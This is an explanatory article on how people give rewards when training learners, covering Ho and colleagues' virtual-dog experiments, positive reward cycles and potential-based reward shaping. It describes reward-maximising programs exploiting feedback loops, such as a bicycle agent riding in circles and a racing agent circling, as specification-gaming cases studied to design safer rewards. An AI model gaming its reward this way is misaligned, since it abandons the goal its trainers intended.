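# Human rewards as feedback on progress, and what this means for reinforcement learning

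## Two ways to read a reward given by a person

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner, whether an animal or a computer program, can improve its behaviour through rewards and punishments. In most computer applications, a programmer decides in advance what will earn a reward. In others, a person watches the learner and rewards or punishes it along the way, as parents do with children and owners with dogs. Researchers call this *evaluative feedback*.

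*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) opens with Alex, a two-year-old who uses the toilet for the first time and gets a hug and some candy from his parents. Alex might think that this is a way to get candy, or that it must have been the right thing to do, since his parents gave him candy for it.

Either thought will lead him to use the toilet again tomorrow. But a child who is after candy may also discover that five short visits a day earn him more candy than one, and he has little reason to keep using the toilet once the candy runs out. A child who has worked out what his parents want has no reason to make the extra visits. Most reinforcement learning algorithms behave like the child who is after candy. Experiments in which people train virtual dogs and virtual children suggest that human teachers mostly expect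 the learner to want to know what is right.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a dog, Fido, has to learn to walk along a garden path to the house, where a bowl of food is waiting. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, here the garden tile Fido is standing on. An *action* is something he can do there, such as walk one tile to the left. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "from any tile on the path, step towards the house". A *reward* is a number that arrives after an action, positive for something good and negative for a punishment. In this example, the bowl of food is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.

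Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with this weighting:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If Fido is three steps from the bowl and walks straight to it, he gets rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, so his return is 0.81.

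The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, such as its current one or the best one. If Fido is two steps from the bowl and will walk straight there after his next move, a step towards the bowl has a value of 0.9. A step away adds two moves to his trip, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Neither step earns a reward itself, so the step towards the bowl is worth more only because of where it leads.

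The difference between reward and value matters a good deal when people give the feedback. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, illustrate it with a jar of honey. Opening the jar has value because it lets you put your hand in, and putting your hand in has value because you then eat honey. If there is no other way to get at the honey, it makes no sense to value opening the jar highly and reaching into it hardly at all. Rewards don't have to fit together in this way, so there is no contradiction when ice cream tastes delicious and then makes a lactose-intolerant person ill. When a parent says "good!", the word could stand for a reward, something nice in itself, or for a value, a remark about where the action leads.

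### Reward as the objective

On the standard reading, reward defines what the learner should achieve. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, and learning is the search for it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, accordingly leaves the user to define a reward function that encourages the desired behaviour. The usual advice is to reward the result, not the steps, and let the learner find out how to achieve it. A chess program should earn its reward only for winning, because a program that also earned points for captured pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

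The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned the idea into the general claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This is called the *reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the claim to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence, a reward function cannot represent a goal if some of the outcomes involved cannot be compared or weighed on a common scale.

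That debate is about which goals a reward function can express. Dog training raises a more modest problem. The goal (reach the house, keep off the flowerbeds) may be very easy to express as a reward function, but the owner may not give treats according to that function.

### What changes when a person gives the reward

Honey and bee stings come from the environment, and they are pleasant or painful whatever anyone intends. An animal that learns to get more honey and fewer stings is doing well. Evaluative feedback, by contrast, comes from someone who wants to change what the learner does. A child who finds candy in a cupboard learns something about the cupboard, but if his parents hand him the candy, he may also learn something about what they want.

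MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, define the difference formally. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, a fixed reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the learner should maximise the return. In the problem they study, a trainer has a *target policy* in mind, the behaviour the learner should end up with, and gives numerical feedback while the learner acts. The learner's goal is to acquire the target policy, and collecting high numbers is at best a means to that. A standard algorithm can still treat the numbers as a reward function, and this has sometimes worked, but the trainer then has to make sure that the feedback contains no loopholes.

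Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues give some everyday cases in which people seem to take feedback as more than a reward. In one, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, which Allen doesn't care for at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way because he has come to like it. If praise were simply a reward to maximise, the habit should fade once the praise stops, just as an animal abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. The story makes the alternative plausible but doesn't prove it. The case is invented, and a defender of the standard reading could reply that perhaps Allen's other readers also like clear sentences, and their approval has replaced the mentor's.

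Research programmes built on the assumption that people learn from praise as they learn from honey have done rather poorly, which gives the same authors a broader reason to doubt it. Psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain how children become socialised through operant conditioning, the theory that behaviour becomes more or less frequent depending on its consequences. The field later turned largely to observation, instruction and other explanations. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish one another often but found few convincing examples. Computer scientists let people train reward-maximising programs, and the programs often unlearned what they had been taught or picked up behaviour that nobody wanted. These failures may have quite different causes, so they are a reason to test the assumption but hardly refute it.

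### Reinforcement or communication

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues framed the question as two hypotheses about how a teacher expects a learner to interpret feedback. The 2019 article develops both in full.

*Feedback as reinforcement* is the hypothesis that teachers use rewards as incentives. They choose rewards and punishments so that a learner who tries to get as much reward as possible will end up with the target behaviour. The learner who suits this kind of teaching is a *reward-maximising learner*. If f₀ is the feedback on the present action and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later ones, this learner works out

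Q(s, a) = f₀ + the highest expected value it can obtain for γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

and picks the action with the highest Q. The teacher's feedback sits exactly where the bowl of food sat in Fido's case.

*Feedback as communication* is the hypothesis that teachers use rewards as signs. A reward means that the action was correct and a punishment means that it was incorrect, in both cases by comparison with the target policy. The learner who suits this teaching is an *action-signalling learner*, who uses the feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants:

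P(target policy | history) ∝ P(target policy) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, target policy) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, target policy) × …

The learner starts with a guess about which behaviour the teacher has in mind, and after each piece of feedback shifts belief towards the behaviours that would have made that feedback likely. Suppose Alex thinks it equally likely that his parents want him to use the toilet or to go on using his nappy. He also expects them to give candy nine times in ten for the right action and one time in ten for the wrong one. One candy for using the toilet raises his belief that the toilet is right from 50% to 90%, and another raises it to about 99%. After that, he learns almost nothing from more candy, whereas a reward-maximising Alex would want the tenth candy as much as the first.

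The two formulas describe two kinds of learner, not the teacher. Ho and colleagues use them to ask which kind a person's rewards and punishments would successfully teach.

The two hypotheses can both be true. Ho and colleagues expect people to mix incentives and signals in many settings, and they note that candy can mean "correct" partly because children like candy. If rewards were arbitrary signs, parents could just as well mark good behaviour with a scolding, which nobody finds natural. The experiments can test the stronger claim that teachers use feedback only as reinforcement.

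### Correct, or better than before?

Ho and colleagues say that a person who uses rewards as signals is telling learners that they are "heading in the right/wrong direction". "Heading in the right direction" can mean that the action matches the target behaviour (*correctness*) or that it is better than what the learner does now (*improvement*). The two are easy to confuse because they often agree.

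The two readings disagree when a learner improves but still doesn't do the right thing. Suppose Fido's owner wants him to use the short path, but he has always walked straight through the flowerbeds. Today he takes a long detour around them. The detour is a mistake if the owner is judging correctness, but it deserves a biscuit if she is judging improvement. The table shows what a teacher who strictly followed each rule would do.

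| What Fido usually does | What he does today | Feedback on correctness | Feedback on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramples the flowerbeds | Takes the detour | Punishment | Reward |
| Tramples the flowerbeds | Takes the short path | Reward | Larger reward |
| Takes the short path | Takes the short path | Reward | Nothing |
| Takes the short path | Takes the detour | Punishment | Punishment |

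In the formal model of Ho and colleagues, "communication" means showing which actions are correct. The teacher rewards the action that belongs to the target policy and punishes the others, regardless of what the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues found, however, that people's feedback depends on the learner's earlier behavior. In their experiment, participants tended to reward a virtual dog for starting a detour if it had previously walked through forbidden tiles, and to punish the same step if the dog had previously done as well or better. The researchers model such feedback with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy would achieve on average from the same state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of methods that adjust rewards during training, also concludes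 that trainers tend to reward improvement on the learner's present competence, but it bases this on MacGlashan and colleagues' work and so is not independent evidence.

The distinction affects how to design a learner. Feedback on correctness depends only on the state and the action, so a designer could write it as a fixed reward function and give it to a standard algorithm, though this produces bad results in many tasks. Feedback on improvement can't be written as a fixed function of state and action, because the same step in the same place earns a biscuit one week and a scolding the next. It can also mislead a learner that expects feedback on correctness, which would take the biscuit for the detour as evidence that the owner had wanted the detour all along. Showing that people do not use rewards as incentives therefore leaves open which of the two kinds of feedback they are giving.

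### Why one action is not enough

Suppose a learner has to press one of two levers, once, and the teacher rewards the left one. A reward-maximising learner has no later feedback to consider, so it values each lever by the feedback on that lever alone and presses left. An action-signalling learner concludes that left is probably the target and also presses left. The teacher would give both learners the same feedback and see the same behaviour from them.

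Ho and colleagues point out that most studies of reward learning use *bandit tasks*, in which people repeatedly choose between slot machines and their choices never lead to a new state. These tasks cannot distinguish incentives from signals. A task that can do so needs several states and a way back to earlier ones, so that rewards for individual good steps can add up to a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. A reward-maximising learner will repeat the loop as long as it yields a net gain, while an action-signalling learner has no reason to.

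Correctness and improvement are easier to tell apart. One state is enough if it offers a bad, a middling and a good action and the teacher sees the learner's habits change. A teacher who comments on correctness will punish the middling action throughout, while one who comments on improvement will reward it while the learner still prefers the bad action and punish it once the learner has adopted the good one.

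### Giving rewards and receiving them

The experiments with virtual dogs and virtual children study which rewards teachers give and how they expect a learner to interpret them. Other experiments study how people understand the rewards and punishments they receive. For instance, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people interpret punishment as a communicative act.

What a person means by a reward does not determine how the learner reads it. Alex's parents may mean the candy as a sign while Alex just tries to get more of it, or they may offer it as a bribe and he may take it as a lesson in what big boys do. Ho and colleagues think it likely that children and dogs can read feedback as communication, because participants in their 2019 experiments reliably taught action-signalling learners. But those learners were simulated, and they leave it to later research to test whether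 real parents set up reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

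## Why rewarding each good step can mislead a reward maximiser

Fido's garden is small enough that we can work out exactly what a reward-maximising dog would do in it. Ho and colleagues draw it as a grid of nine tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path goes up two tiles, then right two tiles, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds.

| Left | Middle | Right |
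|---|---|---|
| path | path | house |
| path | flowerbed | flowerbed |
| start | flowerbed | flowerbed |

Suppose the owner gives +1 whenever Fido takes a step along the path towards the house or steps out of the flowerbeds, and −1 for every other step. The day's training and feedback end when he enters the house. Each reward is sensible on its own. An action-signalling Fido will learn the way to the house from them, but a reward-maximising Fido who cares enough about later rewards will never go in.

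### Counting Fido's points

Take γ = 0.9. If Fido walks straight to the house, his four rewards of 1 give him a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

But he could also turn off one tile short of the house and go back through the flowerbeds. The moves up, up, right, down, down, left return him to the start. They earn him three rewards, two punishments for walking into and through the flowerbeds, and another reward for leaving them:

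1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.656 + 0.590 = 1.915

That is less than 3.44, but he can do it again. Each round is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.531, times as much as the previous one, so going round forever returns 1.915 / (1 − 0.531), or about 4.09.

Fido does even better with a shorter loop, in which he takes one step up and then repeats up, right, down, left forever. Each round contains three rewards and one punishment. A round is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.819, and endless rounds are worth 1.819 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 5.29. With the first step up included, his return is 1 + 0.9 × 5.29 = 5.76, the highest possible on the grid.

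The owner has rewarded only correct steps. Fido still avoids the house because going in earns him one more point and then nothing, while stepping into the flowerbeds loses him one point but lets him earn three more. Ho and colleagues found that human teachers often leave such loops in their feedback.

### Patience and time limits

A less patient dog would go in. With γ = 0.5, the direct walk has the highest return:

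| Route | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the house | 3.44 | 1.88 |
| Six-step loop for ever | 4.09 | 1.62 |
| One step up, then four-step loop for ever | 5.76 | 1.73 |

Fido really makes this choice on the tile next to the house. He can go in for 1 point, or he can take a punishment, collect three rewards and be back on the same tile, where he can still go in. The second option is better if

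−1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 1,

which is true when γ is above about 0.74. A learner with γ = 0 cares only about the latest feedback, so no loop can tempt it.

At γ = 0.5, one round of the four-step loop still brings Fido a net gain of 1.375, counting from the tile above the start. So a loop with a net gain does not always mislead a reward maximiser. Ho and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition in their formal proof, under which a positive reward cycle must depart from the target policy and earn the learner more than the target policy would. If the teacher's feedback never changes and contains such a cycle, a reward-maximising learner cannot end up with the target policy, because it settles on whatever earns the most from every state, and the target policy earns less than that from at least one state.

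A time limit solves the problem only if it is very short. Suppose Fido does not discount future rewards but knows that training stops after a fixed number of steps. With four or five steps, he should go straight in for 4 points, and with six he can do equally well by looping. With seven, he does best to go round the small loop and run out of time just outside the door, with 5 points. With eight steps he can go round once and still reach the house, for 6 points, and with twelve he can go round twice, for 8. Even when he does go in, he first wastes as much time as the limit allows. Ho and colleagues point out that even six steps are enough to cause trouble if the owner also rewards steps back along the path, because Fido can then walk back and forth before he goes in.

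Fido may also have preferences of his own. If he dislikes unnecessary walking so much that each step cancels out half a reward, he no longer gains anything from the four-step loop. If he enjoys flowerbeds, he has even more reason to keep repeating it. Neither Ho and colleagues' analysis of the experiments nor the sums above include such preferences.

### The bicycle that went round in circles

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to help a program learn faster. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. An untrained program is unlikely to reach the goal by accident, so it would learn very little for a long time if it were rewarded only for arriving. They therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal. Researchers call such additional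 rewards *shaping*.

The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It received rewards on the part of the circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the part that led away. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a numerical example. The learner loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To help, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points overall and a step back still loses 1, so the learner gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, there is no limit to what it can collect this way, so even the 100 points for reaching the goal are not enough to make it stop.

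OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a later program that also went round in circles, in a racing game, and suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented it. A person who punished the circling might well have stopped it. But if the person had only praised each stretch driven in the right direction, and given no feedback on the rest, a reward-maximising program would have had another reason to circle.

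### What the owner can do

The simplest way for Fido's owner to get rid of the loop is to stop rewarding the steps along the way and give a biscuit only when Fido enters the house. She still has to punish him for stepping into the flowerbeds, because the five other four-step routes to the house all cross them. If the biscuit is worth 1, the direct walk has a return of 0.73 and no endless loop earns him anything.

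The disadvantage is that Fido gets no encouragement until he has found the house. An action-signalling learner would also be worse off, since Ho and colleagues show that it cannot work out the target policy from this feedback when most of the correct steps get no response.

The owner can instead give smaller rewards along the way. Suppose entering the house still earns 1 point and a wrong step still loses 1, but every other good step earns a third of a point. The three rewards in the small loop now only cancel out the punishment. At γ = 0.9, the direct walk has a return of 1.63 and the loop has a return of only 0.51.

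She can instead keep the rewards as they were and increase the punishments. If Fido does not discount, the punishment for a wrong step has to be 3 points to cancel the three rewards in the loop. At γ = 0.9, about 2.1 points are enough to make him prefer the house, because he discounts the rewards that follow the punishment.

These numbers work for this garden and this dog, but in a larger garden Fido might find a loop with ten good steps for each bad one, and a punishment of 3 would no longer deter him. To prevent this, the owner would have to find every loop that gives a net reward before Fido did.

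### Rewarding progress safely

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add rewards without having to look for loops. Their theorem, as Klassen presents it, starts from a task that already has a reward function R. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any number. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

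F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward is the discounted change in the score. By the theorem, the same policies are best with or without it.

To see why, add up the extra rewards on a walk through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes the same amount away again. It also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends disappears:

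total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the walk ends in s_N, the designer sets Φ(s_N) to 0, so γᴺΦ(s_N) is also 0. If the walk never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards 0 as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If chance affects the learner's movements, the extra rewards still add up to −Φ(s₀) on every walk it might take, and therefore on average.

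In any state s, the extra reward changes the value of every action by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it cannot change which action is best.

### The garden again

Let the potential of each path tile be minus the number of steps left to the house. The start gets −4, the next tiles −3, −2 and −1, and the house 0. Give every flowerbed tile −5. With γ = 0.9, the four steps of the direct walk earn Fido 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so the owner is still rewarding him for each good step. His return is

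1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 1.0 = 4

The six-step loop, repeated for ever, also has a return of 4, and so does the four-step loop whose first step is up. Every route has this return, so these rewards alone give Fido no reason to prefer one route to another.

He therefore needs an underlying reward that makes the target behaviour worthwhile. This reward determines where he should go, while the potential gives him feedback on the way. Suppose he also gets 1 for entering the house and −1 for each step onto a flowerbed. The direct walk now has a return of 4.73, compared with 1.88 for the four-step loop and 1.04 for the six-step loop.

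The problem with the owner's original feedback is easiest to see without discounting. On the tile next to the house, Fido is one step from his goal. If he goes down into the flowerbeds and then left onto the path, he is three steps away, so he has lost two steps of progress. The owner took away a point for the move down and gave it back for the move left, so Fido lost no points overall and could then earn two by making the same progress again. With the potentials above, he loses 4 points for the move down and earns 2 for the move left. This leaves him two points down, and he earns exactly those two points back by returning to where he was.

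Rewarding progress is safe as long as the learner loses as many points for undoing progress as it gained for making it. The punishment must therefore depend on how far the learner had got. Without discounting, Fido must lose 1 point for stepping into the flowerbeds from the start, and 4 points for stepping into them from the tile beside the house. An owner who gives the same scolding in both places is punishing Fido too little in one or too much in the other.

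It also matters that Fido gets points for getting closer to the house, not for being close to it. If he got a biscuit for every moment he spent near the house, he could stay on the doorstep and keep eating. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches in robots that learn to walk. Direct shaping rewards the current score at every moment, while potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in it.

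### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The potential has to be 0 wherever training ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. The learner receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1000γ for entering the second, so it picks the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. The same problem can occur if training stops after a fixed number of steps, because any tile could be the last. The designer has to set the last tile's potential to 0 on that occasion, but the tile can keep its usual potential on others.

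The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will learn quickly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that the extra rewards have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the learner's initial estimates of its action values. This holds for Q-learning, a standard method that improves such estimates by trial and error, and for several related methods. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. If it makes the initial estimates too low, the learner may take an extremely long time to find the goal even once. Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the return that the best policy would earn from each state. One guess at this return is minus the number of steps left.

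Whether other kinds of added reward work depends on the task. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, presents potential-based shaping as the only kind that is safe whatever effects the learner's actions have. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies in a particular task. An owner who knows her garden well can therefore use smaller biscuits or harsher scoldings instead. If she doesn't know which loops Fido might find, it is safer to penalise him for every step of progress he loses.

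## Do people's rewards work as incentives or as signals?

If Fido's owner expects him to collect as many biscuits as he can, she has to make sure that going into the house earns him more than going round in circles. She can reward every good step without worrying about loops if she expects him to learn from the biscuits which steps are right. An experimenter can therefore test how people use rewards by having them train a dog, adding up the rewards and punishments they give around a loop, and checking whether the total is positive.

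If a dog can earn a net positive reward by repeating a loop of actions, the owner's feedback does not suit a reward-maximising dog. Finding no such loop would prove much less, because harsh punishment may eliminate these loops whatever kind of dog the owner has in mind.

Ho and colleagues ran this test in the nine-tile garden. They presented experiments 1a and 2a at a conference in 2015 and published the full series in a 2019 article.

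### One step from each of 24 dogs

In Experiment 1a, 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a "school" of 24 virtual dogs. Their task was to teach each dog to go into the house on its own, keeping to the path and out of the garden. Each dog took a single step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move from one tile to the next. The dogs had different colours, and no dog started where the previous one had stopped, so that participants would not mistake the steps for one dog's continuous walk.

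After each step, the participant responded with a slider that had five marks: a mild but uncomfortable shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and a few treats. Ho and colleagues scored these as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Participants could stop anywhere between the marks, but about four in five responses were at or very close to a mark.

Adding up these numbers assumes that a treat exactly makes up for a shock, and participants may not have seen it that way. So the researchers also asked them what a dog would prefer. Of the 39 participants, 32 thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by three praises over nothing at all, and 35 thought so if there were four praises. They were more divided about shocks. Sixteen thought a dog would accept a shock followed by a biscuit, sixteen thought it would rather have neither, and seven thought it wouldn't care.

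These answers let the researchers check five possible loops without relying on the slider's numbers. They counted a loop through the flowerbeds as positive if the participant's answers implied that a dog would like the feedback it received there. They counted walking back and forth between two path tiles as positive if both steps earned a reward. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 participants left at least one positive loop.

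The slider values support the same conclusion. The six-step loop earned 1.20 on average, but it would have earned 2 from a teacher who gave treats for every right step and a shock for every wrong one. The researchers also calculated that a very patient reward maximiser (γ = 0.99) would go back to a tile it had already visited if given the feedback from 38 of the 39 participants.

The slider allowed at most a few treats, so participants could not make the house more attractive by offering a larger reward there. But they could have solved the problem by giving smaller rewards on the way.

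### Biscuits or compliments

A slider that includes both a biscuit and "Good dog!" could muddle the question, because the biscuit is arguably an incentive and the praise a message. In Experiment 1b, the researchers gave 40 new participants a purely physical scale, with a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise.

Physical and verbal feedback produced similar results: 36 of 40 participants left a positive loop on the physical scale, and 35 of 40 did on the verbal scale. Loops through the flowerbeds were somewhat more common with physical feedback (27 participants against 22), but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of 40. Larger groups might reveal a modest difference. Still, most people left positive loops even when they could give only biscuits and shocks, and so had good reason to think about incentives.

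### Rewarding the path rather than the step

Ho and colleagues also grouped the participants of Experiment 1a by how similar their feedback was. Fifteen rewarded the right steps and punished the wrong ones, including steps back along the path, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. The researchers call this *state training*, because the feedback depends on the state the dog ends up in. The remaining eight fit neither pattern.

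| What the dog does | Teachers who mark steps right or wrong | State trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps along the path towards the house | Reward | Reward |
| Steps back along the path | Punishment | Reward |
| Steps from the path into the flowerbeds | Punishment | Punishment |
| Steps out of the flowerbeds onto the path | Reward | Reward |

The sizes of the groups depend on how one measures similarity. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues used a different measure and got two groups of 17, with five people in neither group. Only one of the 39 participants gave the kind of feedback that would suit a reward maximiser.

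Neither hypothesis predicted state training, and it is a bad way to train a reward maximiser. Suppose that every step onto the path or into the house earns Fido 1 point. With γ = 0.9, walking directly into the house has a return of 3.44, while walking up and down the path for ever has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If his owner marks steps right or wrong instead, Fido goes in as long as γ is below about 0.74, but with a state trainer he stays out at any γ above 0, because going in earns the same as stepping back and then the rewards stop.

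State training does not suit a simple action-signalling learner very well either. Such a learner assumes each tile has one right action. If it gets the same praise for going up the path and for coming back down, it can't tell which its teacher wants. A state trainer must be relying on the dog to know something more, perhaps that it is supposed to end up in the house.

Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest of the task later, or may have assumed that a dog can tell path from garden and will apply what it learns on one path tile to the others. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned going to the house when they described the goal beforehand, so misunderstanding the task could explain only a minority of cases.

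Nearly everyone in Experiment 1a gave feedback that would mislead a patient reward maximiser, but fewer than half clearly used it to mark steps as right or wrong. The state trainers also seem to have been telling the dog something, but their message was more like "you're allowed to be here".

### A dog that gets better

Participants in Experiment 1 never saw the same dog twice. After watching a dog take a single step, they may not have thought about what it would do next. They may also have treated every dog as a beginner. A teacher who rewards each step at first could still remove the loops later by cutting those rewards.

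In Experiment 2a, 37 people therefore trained one dog over eight game days. Each day, the dog started at the bottom left and took up to six steps. The instructions promised a bonus that depended on how well the dog would do on its own afterwards. In fact, the researchers had fixed all its steps in advance and paid everyone the full bonus. The dog made only mistakes on the first two days, improved over the next three, and walked straight to the house on days 6 and 7. On day 8, it walked the six-step loop. All participants rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, even though its steps were fixed.

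The loop still yielded 0.67 points on average. Participants had cut their rewards for correct steps on the path by only about 0.03 points a day and still gave about 0.65 per step on day 8.

Two perfect days may be too few for a teacher to decide that the dog has learned the task. In Experiment 2b, 41 new participants trained a dog that was perfect on all seven days from day 5 to day 11 and walked the loop on day 12.

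| Experiment | Perfect days before the loop | Average total for the loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None (24 separate dogs) | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| 2a | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 2b | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

After seven perfect days, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants still gave about 0.43 for a correct step on the path, somewhat less than praise.

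The average combines people who behaved very differently. Ho's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, which is based partly on the same experiments, gives the individual results. In Experiment 2b, 21 of the 41 participants still rewarded the dog for the loop. Seventeen reduced their rewards by a statistically significant amount over the perfect days, and only three stopped giving them altogether.

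The dog also walked only one loop, and a shorter one might well have earned a net reward. Suppose that leaving the flowerbeds earned as much as a correct step on the path, about 0.43 points. The six-step loop has four good steps and two bad ones, so its total of 0.19 means that each bad step lost about 0.77. The four-step loop has three good steps and one bad one, so it would still have earned about half a point per round. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows why Ho and colleagues are right not to conclude from the result that all the rewarding loops had disappeared.

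### Why the rewards fade

The fading rewards are the best evidence in these experiments that people's rewards work as incentives. An owner worried about loops should reduce the rewards for intermediate steps, and on average the participants did.

But if they wanted to get rid of the loops, they were very slow about it. A reward maximiser would start exploiting a loop as soon as it found one, so its teacher can't wait for a week of correct walks to the house before acting. She could also stop the loop from yielding a net reward in a single day.

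The participants may have had other reasons. Some were probably bored by day 12. A teacher who uses rewards as signals also has less and less to say, just as Alex's parents do after the first few pieces of candy.

Or the participants may have been comparing the dog with its earlier behavior. A step towards the house is progress on day 3 but routine on day 11. Ho considers this possibility in his thesis and points out that teachers who mainly reward improvement would give less once the dog seems to have learned the task. By day 12, a teacher who judged only improvement would have stopped giving rewards, while one who judged only correctness would not have reduced them. The average that day was 0.43, which lies between these predictions. It could mean that each participant cared about both correctness and improvement, or that some kept up their rewards while others let them fade. The individual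 results make the second explanation look plausible.

To reward improvement, a teacher has to notice it. After each game day, participants rated the dog's current ability and, from day 2 on, its improvement since the day before. In Experiment 2a, the ability ratings very closely followed the dog's actual chance of taking the right step (average correlation 0.95), but the improvement ratings followed the day-to-day changes much less closely (0.44). Experiment 2b had similar results (0.93 and 0.49).

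Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more steps to judge improvement than to judge ability. The size of the difference is unclear, because in 2015 they reported a correlation of 0.85 for improvement in Experiment 2a. The participants still had at least a rough idea of whether the dog was getting better.

Experiment 2 can't show whether people based their feedback on the dog's progress. Everyone saw the same dog improve in the same way, so the effect of its progress can't be separated from the effect of time passing. MacGlashan and colleagues ran a better test, in which people saw dogs with different histories take the same step.

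### Could the loops be mistakes?

Perhaps the participants did want to set incentives but did it badly. They may have missed the six-step loop, because noticing it requires imagining a dog that turns back at the door, walks through the flowerbeds and starts again. Nobody in Experiment 1 saw a dog do this, and in Experiment 2 it happened once, when training was nearly over. Ho and colleagues remark that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Randløv and Alstrøm, for example, unintentionally set rewards that led their bicycle to go round in circles.

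The questions about what dogs prefer only partly answer this objection. The responses show that participants thought a dog would like the feedback it got in the loop, but not that anyone thought of the loop while moving the slider. To find out whether the rewards were a mistake or a choice, researchers would have to let teachers watch a learner exploit their rewards and see whether the teachers change them.

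Ho found no clear sign that people who know dogs create fewer loops, as we would expect if the loops were beginners' mistakes. In Experiment 1a, dog owners and parents rewarded the loop about as much as everyone else. In Experiment 2a, dog owners rewarded it more than other participants did, 1.16 points against 0.44. In Experiment 2b, people with some experience of training dogs reduced their rewards more consistently once the dog was perfect, but owning a dog made no difference.

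Ho also compared participants by gender, politics and attitude to gambling, and with so many comparisons, a few are likely to be significant by chance. He suggests that the tendency to teach in this way may be innate, which seems premature. Only about a third of the 39 participants in Experiment 1a owned a dog, so a real difference between owners and non-owners could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A dog that can't wait

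Someone who thinks rewards work as incentives could also say that the participants imagined a dog that cares only about its next reward and so ignores loops. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, 2020) provides some support for this. In that experiment, people taught Q-learning programs fairly efficiently when the programs gave little weight to future rewards and adjusted quickly to each new reward.

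This explanation works well for the 15 participants who marked steps right or wrong. A reward maximiser with γ = 0 and an action-signalling learner would both learn the way to the house from these participants' feedback, so we can't tell from that feedback which kind of learner they expected.

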